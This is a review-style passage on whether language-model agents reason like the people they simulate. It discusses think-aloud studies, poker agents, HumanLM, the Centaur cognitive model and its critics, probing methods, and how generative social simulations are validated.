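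People and models also differed when they got problems wrong. People's traces were much less coherent for wrong answers than for right ones (1.02 compared with 1.81), and people devoted more of the trace to their own limits, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." The models' traces were almost as coherent for wrong answers as for right ones, with a difference of only 0.18. A lack of checking was a better sign that a model had failed, as the models' verification score was 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

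Models and people differed more in self-monitoring as problems became more open-ended. From the story calculations to the case analyses, verification fell by 0.76 in the models' traces and 0.16 in people's. Self-awareness fell by 0.16 in the models' traces but rose by 0.12 in people's. The questions that simulations are meant to answer, such as those about cameras or healthcare, are more like the case analyses, so they may show the largest differences.

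However, the models solved the problems without personas, so the study compares their default reasoning with people's and doesn't test how well they simulate anyone. Some of the results may also arise because people spoke while the models wrote. People tend to leave out well-practised steps when they think aloud, and GPT-4.1 may detect order more easily in tidy prose than in a transcript of speech. This explanation fits the results for self-awareness and context awareness less well, because people showed more of both even though their traces were shorter.

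The coding scheme also measures the form of reasoning more than its content. The tenant and her neighbour could get the same score for reasoning about cause and effect, even though she thinks cameras will reduce her privacy and he thinks they will raise the rent. A test of representational adequacy would have to distinguish between these two beliefs.

### Simulated students who know too much

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to play a student. They used 630 remarks that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems with a tutoring program. The model received a student's previous remark and an instruction to continue as a novice. An extended prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

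The model's remarks were longer and more orderly than the students'. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model replied with a complete multi-step solution. When a student decided to get the second hint, the model explained how to solve the whole problem.

Borchers and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the model's remarks were to what the students said next. The score is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts that a language model represents identically. The model's remarks scored 0.16, and 0.19 with the extended information. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step.

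The coherence test does have a human benchmark, which is what the students themselves said next. The model's remarks were more similar to the preceding conversation than the students' were, by 0.22 with the basic information and 0.44 with the extended information. The extra detail made the model slightly better at predicting what a student would say, but it also widened the gap in coherence between the model and real novices.

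The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the average probability it gave them was 69%, or 83% with the extended information. Its probabilities barely separated the steps students got right from the ones they got wrong. In a pair with one of each, the step a student got right received the higher probability only 53% of the time, or 57% with the extended information, and guessing would give 50%. When the model had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success 42% of the time, or 56% with the extended information, so much of the overestimate depended on how the researchers asked.

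The study covers only ten students, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. The prompts were also deliberately short and did not describe how novices think, so better prompts might help. Developers often try to make an agent more realistic by giving it more information, but in this study that made two of the problems worse. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, also produced overly coherent remarks and overestimated the students.

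### Whether agents act on the reasons they give

Even if an agent's reasons match a person's, they may not determine what it does. Wang tested this with agents playing poker, because a program can calculate a reasonable move for each hand. Wang checked separately whether an agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent carries out that decision.

The agents almost always carried out their decisions. When they had to state the decision on a separate line, their move contradicted it only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead looked for the decision in the agents' ordinary text by searching for phrases such as "best to call", Haiku seemed inconsistent 26% of the time and Gemini 22%, mainly because the search picked up options the agents had considered and rejected.

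The reasoning was less reliable. In a separate test, each agent estimated its chance of winning and its pot odds, which are the amount it must pay to stay in divided by the size of the pot after that payment. It also had to restate a rule: fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The difference was more than 0.05, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku called and explained that its hand had only "marginal strength".

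Misapplied rules of this kind made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could analyse, and in 99.5% of these cases the agent was too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so the problem varies greatly between models.

An agent simulating the tenant could fail in the same way. It might list privacy and mistrust as strong objections and then answer 5 because the model tends to give moderate answers. Its stated reasons would match hers but would not have determined its answer. Even an answer that follows from the stated reasons would not prove that the trace was faithful, because the answer could still have another cause.

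People also break their own rules. A nervous player might well call with a hand he knows he should raise. But Wang's poker agents were not simulating particular people, so the study has no human rate of rule-breaking for comparison.

### Beliefs about people and behaviour as those people

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared models' stated beliefs about people with how the models act when playing those people. They used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to send back.

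The researchers asked each model how attributes such as age, education and openness to experience affect the amount people send. They then had it play 50 personas and checked whether the amounts sent by different groups followed the order it had predicted. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine attributes was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

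All three models predicted the order perfectly for openness, but the correlations for education were negative. The models also predicted that the attributes would matter more than they did in the game. The individual figures are rough because there were only 50 personas, and an attribute with two values, such as US citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1.

Mannekote and colleagues then put beliefs into the agents' prompts. When an agent received the model's own stated beliefs, the correlation between those beliefs and its play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost 0 for Gemma. When they altered the beliefs slightly, the agents mostly failed to follow them, with correlations of 0.30 and −0.14 for the two Llama models and 0.08 for Gemma.

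A researcher who writes the tenant's reasons into an agent's persona therefore can't assume that those reasons will guide its answers. The agent might repeat them because they are in the prompt and still answer on some other basis, which would make its trace adequate but unfaithful.

The models also predicted their own moves over six rounds, and their errors generally grew the further ahead they predicted. These models are old, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason may be more consistent. The poker results for DeepSeek-Reasoner fit that suggestion, but they come from one model in a different game.

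### HumanLM: training a simulator to describe the person first

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to try to improve its reasons. The simulator, HumanLM, predicts how a particular person will reply to something, such as a news video or an email. It learns to write descriptions, called latent states, of six aspects of the person's state of mind: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and communication style. To simulate someone, it writes a reasoning trace that combines these descriptions, then writes the reply.

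The researchers started with the open model Qwen3-8B and used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher reward. The model writes several versions of a latent state or a reply. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, compares them with the person's real reply and gives each a score, which serves as the reward. It identifies one to three key points in the real reply and rates how well the generated text matches each one, from 0 to 1. The score for *K* key points with match values *m* is:

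*C* = (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₖ) ÷ *K*

score = max(0, min(1, *C* − *P*))

*C* is the average match, and *P* is a penalty for irrelevant, unsupported or contradictory content. Suppose the tenant replies to the landlord, "Cameras on the stairs, and you keep the recordings? No thanks." The judge might pick out two points: she opposes the cameras, and she objects to the landlord keeping the recordings. A description that matched the first point fully (1.0) and the second partly (0.5), but added a small unsupported claim (a penalty of 0.2), would score 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

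Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six collections of real writing: comments on news videos, book reviews, Reddit discussions of personal dilemmas, responses to political blogs, chats with AI assistants and office emails. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the replies. HumanLM beat the best alternative on each collection by an average of 16.3%, with gains ranging from 4.3% to 36.0%. These are relative gains on low scores. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative overall. Models trained to copy people's wording did worst. They captured the tone well but often took the opposite position.

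The researchers also recruited 111 people, who answered questions about themselves and wrote a reply to a Reddit post. Each person then compared their own reply with three simulated ones, shown in random order. Forty-six people (41.4%) rated HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, 34 chose the reply from the original model with reasoning switched on, and 31 chose the reply from a model trained only on the quality of its replies. HumanLM's similarity ratings were higher than both other models' by a statistically significant margin. The paper gives both 55.9% and 68.6% as the share of people who thought HumanLM's reply was mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, so the correct figure is unclear.

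HumanLM infers its latent states from behaviour, because the judge scores them against the text of people's replies. Nobody asked the people who wrote those replies what they believed or felt. If the tenant and her neighbour both wrote "No thanks" for different reasons, the model would still be rewarded for describing them in the same way.

The penalty could even discourage a correct description. If the tenant opposed the cameras because an earlier landlord had let himself into her flat, but she didn't mention it, the judge could treat that reason as an unsupported assumption. HumanLM's results are therefore good evidence that describing someone's stance and goals helps a model predict what they will write, but little evidence about reasons people don't state.

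HumanLM's overall gain also did not extend to beliefs on the Reddit discussions. It matched people's stance better than the original model with reasoning did (49.9 compared with 42.7), but matched their beliefs less well (26.9 compared with 29.8). Stance may be easier to learn because a reply usually makes it obvious.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) checked a later simulator more directly. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, they trained models to write a user's private thoughts about a chatbot's answer, and a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had inferred the thoughts and ratings in the training data from chat records, but Naous and colleagues also compared the simulators' ratings with those real users gave in 909 other conversations. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for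 models of the same sizes that were only prompted to act as users.

This confirms that the ratings contain some information about how satisfied people were, but nobody checked the thoughts against what users were thinking. Writing the thoughts may not have improved the ratings. On the chat records, a simulator that produced only ratings matched the inferred ratings slightly better than one that also wrote thoughts and other feedback (correlations of 0.45 and 0.43), although the ratings-only simulator's messages were less realistic.

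### When people are wrong about their own reasons

Asking people for their reasons would not necessarily reveal the real ones. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and strongly favoured the one on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, almost all said it had not.

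Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about an experiment often explained the participants' behaviour much as the participants did. They concluded that the participants were applying common ideas about why people do things rather than observing their own minds.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People can usually say what they are currently thinking about, but if asked later why they did something, they may have to work out a plausible answer. Borchers and colleagues likewise prefer recordings of people thinking aloud because these avoid the distortions of later reconstruction. HugAgent's questions about what influences what are more open to Nisbett and Wilson's criticism.

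Thinking aloud still leaves out anything a person doesn't notice. The tenant could mention that she was remembering her earlier landlord, but not that she would have given a milder answer if the questionnaire had begun with questions about burglaries. People also want to make a good impression, and she might hide her mistrust if the landlord had commissioned the interview.

Kim and Boggust therefore recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Members of the population should recognise the agents' reasoning as their own, the reasoning should agree with what is known about the setting, and the reasons should be distributed correctly across the population. Researchers should not rely on earlier studies alone, because a simulation could then never reveal a reason those studies had missed.

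If an agent's reasons match people's reports, it can reproduce how people explain themselves. Whether the match is also evidence of people's real reasons depends on whether the agent's errors are independent of theirs. Suppose the tenant and the agent each name her real main reason 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over four other reasons, they agree on the real reason 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on the same wrong one about 2% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 4). When they agree, they are right about 96% of the time.

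If the agent always makes the same mistakes as the tenant, the two always agree but are still right only 70% of the time, so their agreement is no extra evidence that they are right. Shared mistakes are likely because language models learn from text in which people explain their behaviour. For example, a model playing one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would probably also say it chose the stockings for their quality.

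An intervention can show whether stated reasons are useful, even if they are incomplete. The landlord could make his promise about footage and compare the tenants who had mentioned privacy with those who had mentioned the rent. If only the first group becomes less opposed, the stated reasons help him predict whom the promise will sway, and agents that give those reasons should respond in the same way. If both groups become equally less opposed, the reasons don't help him predict this, however closely the agents reproduce them.

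## Comparing the computation: Centaur and tests of cognitive plausibility

An agent could share a tenant's answers and reasons and still fail at computation matching, which requires it to use the same kind of process as the tenant. Much of the recent debate about this requirement concerns Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*).

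### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript describes in words what one participant saw and did. In a slot-machine experiment, for example, it lists the instructions, each machine the participant chose, and the points they won.

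The model read the whole transcript, but the training adjusted it only to predict the participant's choices. Llama's own parameters stayed fixed, and the researchers trained small added components amounting to 0.15% of that number. They measured the errors with the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and *n* is the number of choices. A lower NLL is better. Guessing at random between two options gives an NLL of 0.69, and an NLL of 0.44 means that the model gave the person's choice a typical probability of 64%.

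### The two-step task

Much of the argument about Centaur concerns one experiment, the two-step task. A participant chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

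Suppose ship A usually goes to the red planet but this time lands on the blue one, where an alien hands over treasure. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will choose ship A again, which psychologists call model-free learning. Someone who thinks about the routes will choose ship B, because it usually goes to the blue planet. This is model-based learning, and it values each ship by where it is likely to go:

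value of a ship = 0.7 × best alien on its usual planet + 0.3 × best alien on the other planet

If the best red alien gives treasure 30% of the time and the best blue one 80%, ship A is worth 0.45 and ship B 0.65. Many researchers think people mix the two kinds of learning.

### New people, new stories and brain scans

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101, including a two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships, a slot-machine game with a third option, and a set of logical reasoning problems. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

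| Test (NLL, lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. When it played the two-step task by itself, some runs showed model-free learning, some showed model-based learning and some showed a mixture of the two, as people's runs do.

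The researchers then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted the region's activity from the model's internal activity. Predictions from Centaur were better than those from Llama at every layer they compared. The correlation between Centaur's predictions and the measured brain activity peaked at about 0.37, which accounts for roughly 14% of the variation. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, Centaur improved on Llama's correlations by only 0.007 on average, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

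Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur "can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", and that the extra training brought its internal representations closer to human brain activity. They call it a foundation model of human cognition, but leave the task of turning it into a unified theory of cognition to future research. They do not claim that it reaches a choice by the same steps as a person. Their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, had called it "the first foundation model of human cognition", and their institute announced it under a bolder title, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

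### Does Centaur use the task or the pattern of choices?

A model can predict people's choices well without using information about the task they are doing. Suppose a participant repeats her previous choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this pattern has an NLL of 0.50, better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models even with no task in the prompt, and that in other tasks it did worse than the cognitive models when they removed participants' earlier choices.

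Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another they left only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

Centaur's predictions got worse in every condition. With no instructions or with the misleading order, it still predicted better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

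The misleading order is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript shows this participant pressing other keys despite the order. A person who read it would also expect her to keep doing so. Deleting the instructions has a similar problem, because the trials still reveal most of the task. One of them describes a tree's leaves and branches and the points the participant would have won by planting it. The result with only key presses is the strongest evidence, because that version removes all information about the task.

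*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides the best evidence against the view that a model like Centaur only continues a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic wording, while keeping the participants' choices. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models were also sensitive to the order of trials when earlier responses determined that order, but not when the trials were independent.

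Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on Centaur itself, and Liu and Ding chose tasks where Centaur had done unusually well, so both results could be right. Such models seem to use the content of most tasks, but to rely on patterns in the choices when those patterns are informative enough.

Even when a model uses the content, that doesn't make its process human. Oh and Gobet found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. They say that models of this kind specify no mechanism and don't explain how a person generates a choice. They recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of their 14 models with extra training beat the best model without it.

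### Predicting a person and acting alone

Centaur normally predicts each choice from everything the participant has done so far. If she changes strategy, it can get the first new choice wrong and then use that choice to adjust its later predictions. A generative agent has to act on its own earlier choices, so it has no participant's record to correct it.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference between predicting choices and making them, using two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the models played on their own, Llama behaved more like the learner. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end.

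The simulated learner was a standard learning model, but Namazova and colleagues also used human data from the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur made the best choice as the game went on and found that it failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left, so its similar total did not mean it played the way people do.

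Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test outside its training data. In the test, participants have to work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

Other critics say that Centaur lacks basic human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to Science (2025), critics' examples include recalling far more digits than people can and responding faster than humans can. A language model can access every digit in its prompt, including those in a long list that a person would mostly forget.

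### Prediction without a mechanism

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur's method would fit data showing that pattern just as well as it fits real human data. If Centaur's predictions had been poor, nobody could have said whether the fault lay in the training data, the network or some idea about the mind.

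This objection applies more to the training method than to the finished model, which does rule out some behaviour. In a test based on economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of an artificial player's. But a model trained the same way on the artificial player's choices could presumably learn to predict those instead, so Centaur's success doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

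Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study how people choose between two products rated by experts. They asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to describe participants' strategy, turned its description into a formula, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the formula did not. People sometimes preferred the product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers changed the formula to allow for this, its score on a measure that penalises both errors and complexity fell from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5. Centaur helped them find a readable theory, but it could have done so even if its computation were unlike a person's.

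Supporters also stress the range of tasks Centaur can do. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that it was the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject". *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) treats Centaur's success on new tasks as evidence that it transfers regularities in behaviour from one task to another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) goes further and trains a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another, which is closer to what a digital twin has to do.

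When Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they did not respond. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that the results do not refute the wider programme, because they cover four tasks and Centaur still does best with its full prompt. But he thinks they shift the burden of proof to the programme's supporters.

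### The ascription fallacy and the Minimal Cognitive Grid

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse Centaur's supporters of the *ascription fallacy*, which is to conclude that an AI system computes like a person because it performs like one, and then to explain its behaviour with theories about people. For example, a psychologist might explain a person's choice of ship B by model-based learning, but the same choice by Centaur doesn't show that it compared the routes.

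The accusation applies more to the bolder publicity than to the article by Binz and colleagues, although calling Centaur a model of cognition invites the same inference. Da Pelo and colleagues also propose measuring how far such an inference is justified, using the Minimal Cognitive Grid. Antonio Lieto introduced the grid in 2021, and it scores a system on three dimensions.

*Functional/structural ratio* compares what a system merely imitates with what it does by a human mechanism. The assessors choose a theory of how people do the task, derive constraints from it, and give each constraint a weight. A system gets 1 for a constraint if it has the mechanism and 0 if it only produces the same effect. The weighted total is *S*, and the ratio is:

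ratio = (1 − *S*) ÷ (*S* + 0.01)

A ratio above 1 counts as mainly functional. The assessors then convert the ratio to a score from 0 to 1 using 1 ÷ (1 + ratio), so more human mechanisms give a higher score.

*Generality* is the range of abilities the system covers. Half of the score comes from four cognitive areas (numbers, reasoning, vision and language) and half from sensing and moving. *Performance match* compares the system's accuracy, errors and response times with people's.

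Da Pelo and colleagues used four constraints for the two-step task. Centaur failed the constraint on learning from each reward as it arrives, because its parameters don't change during the task, and the constraint on planning with the routes, because it has no explicit representation of them. It also failed the constraint on having a limited memory. It passed only the constraint on keeping information in memory between steps, which has a weight of one sixth, so *S* is 0.17, the ratio is 4.72 and the converted score is 0.17.

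| Dimension | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Functional/structural ratio (converted) | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Performance match | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Overall | | 0.42 |

Da Pelo and colleagues left response times out of the last dimension. Binz and colleagues had shown that people took longer to make choices for which Centaur's predictions were less certain. But that uncertainty comes from the same probabilities Centaur uses to predict choices, so it isn't separate evidence about how long any process takes.

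### Would another judge give Centaur 0.42?

Da Pelo and colleagues call the grid non-subjective, but its largest component depends on their judgements. When they raised and lowered the weights by 30%, Centaur's overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51. They did not vary the constraints or ask other people to score the system.

Another judge might reasonably score the constraint on learning differently. Centaur's parameters are frozen, but each new reward enters its prompt and can change its next choice, which could count as learning from each reward as it arrives. *S* would then be 0.5 and the ratio 0.98, just below the line between functional and structural systems. The overall score would rise to about 0.59, outside the range that Da Pelo and colleagues found by changing the weights.

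The constraints also favour the theory they come from, which holds that people mix model-free and model-based learning. A simple program written from that theory would meet nearly all of them. If it failed only on limited memory and matched people's performance perfectly, it would score about 0.67 even with no generality. Yet Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, who collected the magic-carpet data, argued in 2020 that people in this task rely mainly on model-based learning. Judges who accept their view would choose different constraints.

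The accuracy score has a more basic flaw. Da Pelo and colleagues had no human score to compare with Centaur's NLL of 0.51, so they used a cognitive model's 0.58. The grid deducts points for a difference in either direction, so Centaur loses points for predicting people better than the cognitive model does. Centaur scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0.07), or 0.93, while random guessing, with an NLL of 0.69, would score 0.90.

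Researchers also disagree about how many of the psychologist Allen Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of the mind Centaur meets. The criteria include learning from the environment and working in real time. According to Orr and colleagues, the supplement to the Centaur article says that Centaur meets most of them. Orr and colleagues give it a yes on only three.

The grid is still useful for making people state which human mechanisms they think a system has. To test whether its scores are reliable, several groups of experts would have to independently choose constraints and score the same systems, then report how often they agreed.

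### Matching Centaur without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's results are easy to reproduce. They gave five general-purpose language models the two-step task and a file about its rewards, but did not train them on human choices. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had an NLL of 0.54, and the others ranged from 0.55 to 0.58. All were worse than Centaur's 0.51 but better than the published 0.61 for the cognitive model. Llama 4 Maverick's difference from Centaur was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095).

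However, the file showed the models which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which the human participants could not know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the NLL rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to random guessing. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a system can approach Centaur's score in a very unhuman way, here by seeing the outcomes in advance. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model can predict people equally well from the information those people had.

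The scores are also not strictly comparable. Da Pelo and colleagues couldn't read most of the models' probabilities directly, so they estimated them by asking for each choice 150 times and counting the answers. They sampled at a temperature of 0, which leaves little randomness, so the counts may be poor estimates of the models' real probabilities.

Their brain comparison has a similar weakness. They asked three of the models to write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every choice. The average correlations with people's brain scans were 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. These figures aren't directly comparable with Centaur's 0.37 because they measure something different.

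The instructions included an example of typical activity across the regions. If some regions are always more active than others during the task, a model can get a high correlation by copying the example every time. Centaur's figure measures how well its internal activity tracks changes within a single region, and a model can't track those changes by copying a fixed profile. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the two figures can't be compared directly, and conclude only that a correlation across regions is weak evidence of a human-like process.

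Orr and colleagues' better objection to the brain evidence is that a regression could connect Centaur to the brain just because both have to register what is happening in the task, such as which ship was chosen and whether it led to treasure. They could still use that information in completely different ways. The regression also needs a separate fit for each person and brain region, so it doesn't show that any part of Centaur corresponds to any part of the brain.

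### Finding a belief and changing it

More direct evidence would come from finding the relevant state inside a model and changing it. Binz and colleagues suggest examining Centaur's internal representations, but leave this to future work. Researchers usually begin with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. If **h** is the list of numbers at one layer, a probe might estimate the probability that the simulated tenant believes the landlord will delete his footage:

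P(belief) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

The researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* on examples with known answers, and σ converts the total to a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, they change **h** in the direction of **w**, as if the tenant had become more confident in the promise, and check whether the agent's answers change as predicted.

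The test needs good controls, because a large enough change to a model's activity will disrupt almost any answer. The intervention should raise the agent's support for cameras without changing its opinion of the rent. A change of equal size in a random direction should not have the same effect.

The same method could show whether Centaur plans in the two-step task. Researchers could look for a representation of which ship usually goes to which planet, then reverse it. If Centaur uses the routes as a model-based learner does, the values of the ships in the earlier example should swap, and it should switch to preferring ship A. Da Pelo and colleagues based their judgement on Centaur's design, and this test would replace that judgement with a measurement.

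Experiments on other models show that this can work. In 2022, a team led by Kenneth Li trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, the team could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered one piece in the model's representation of the board, it predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model stored the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Researchers who look only for their own categories may therefore miss or misread the ones a model uses.

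In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues applied similar methods to beliefs. They gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other seeing. The model labelled the characters, objects and states by their order in the story. When asked what a character believed, it used these labels to look up the matching state. When the researchers copied the model's internal states from one story into another, its answers changed as this explanation predicted.

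The 2026 study of false beliefs by Sahin and colleagues also changed a model's answers by adding an internal signal, but much the same mechanism handled outdated photographs. These results are among the clearest demonstrations that models hold states that work somewhat like beliefs within a story. They concern simple facts, such as what is in a container, not opinions that depend on several reasons.

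They also concern the beliefs a model attributes to a character. A model can represent that a tenant distrusts her landlord without holding any view of him itself. For a generative agent, the character's belief is the one that matters, so a probe has to give different results for the tenant and her neighbour even when both oppose the cameras.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be mostly accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across topics, and affect what the model does. A state that meets all four could still differ from a human belief. The tenant's mistrust lasts overnight, makes her notice the landlord's car and affects how she reads his next letter. The agent's version may last only as long as the text is in its prompt and affect only its next answer.

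The agent's internal state may also change differently from a tenant's belief. Researchers can't edit a tenant's state as they can a model's, but they can tell both the tenant and the agent about the landlord's promise, later tell both that he has broken it, and record the tenant's ratings and the agent's internal state each time. If the tenant's mistrust rises above its original level while the agent's state only returns to where it began, the agent has something like a belief, but one that responds differently to a broken promise.

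## Matching the evidence to the claim

How much evidence a simulation needs depends on what its authors claim. Kim and Boggust propose three rules for reporting simulations. Researchers should state their claim, including the people and situation it covers, and match the evidence to it. If the claim is about reasons, they should also keep each decision's scenario, reasoning and action together.

Kim and Boggust give "Teens post less" as an example of a claim about behaviour, which a comparison with real posting rates can support. "Teens hold back because of risk rather than disinterest" is a claim about process, so it also needs evidence about teenagers' reasons. In the landlord example, "most tenants will accept cameras with a two-day limit on footage" is a forecast, while "the limit will ease their worry about privacy" is an explanation.

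Keeping the full records lets the people concerned object to a simulation. For example, one might get the number of silent teenagers right but attribute fear of judgement to the wrong ones, and teenagers who read the agents' reasoning could notice. But a platform could also learn from the records which features frighten users into silence, and use those features to suppress speech more efficiently. Kim and Boggust therefore want the communities concerned to have a say in what researchers collect, how they store it and what they use it for.

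### Why validation is the central difficulty

Researchers have built simulations of society from simple rule-following agents since the 1970s, and critics have long complained that these simulations aren't properly checked against reality. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) argues that language models may make this problem worse. Agents built on them seem more realistic, but their workings are opaque, their answers vary from run to run, and they carry biases from their training data.

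Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by its *operational validity*, which means that its output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. The simulation doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. They look for a test of the outcome or mechanism the model is about, evidence from real people, and results from more than one run.

Of the 35 papers reviewed, 15 relied only on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Some of the objective checks tested the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm affects what people share, showing that its posts are written like real posts provides little evidence about sharing. Other papers checked whether the agents reproduced a well-known social pattern, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of that pattern. One person classified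 all the papers, and the search ended in March 2025, so the counts are a rough picture of early practice.

Older simulations usually earned trust because modellers had fitted the agents carefully to data or had kept the model so simple that anyone could see how the outcome arose, as in Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Language-model agents are hard to fit to a population and too complex to understand in this way, so Larooij and Törnberg fear that they offer neither advantage.

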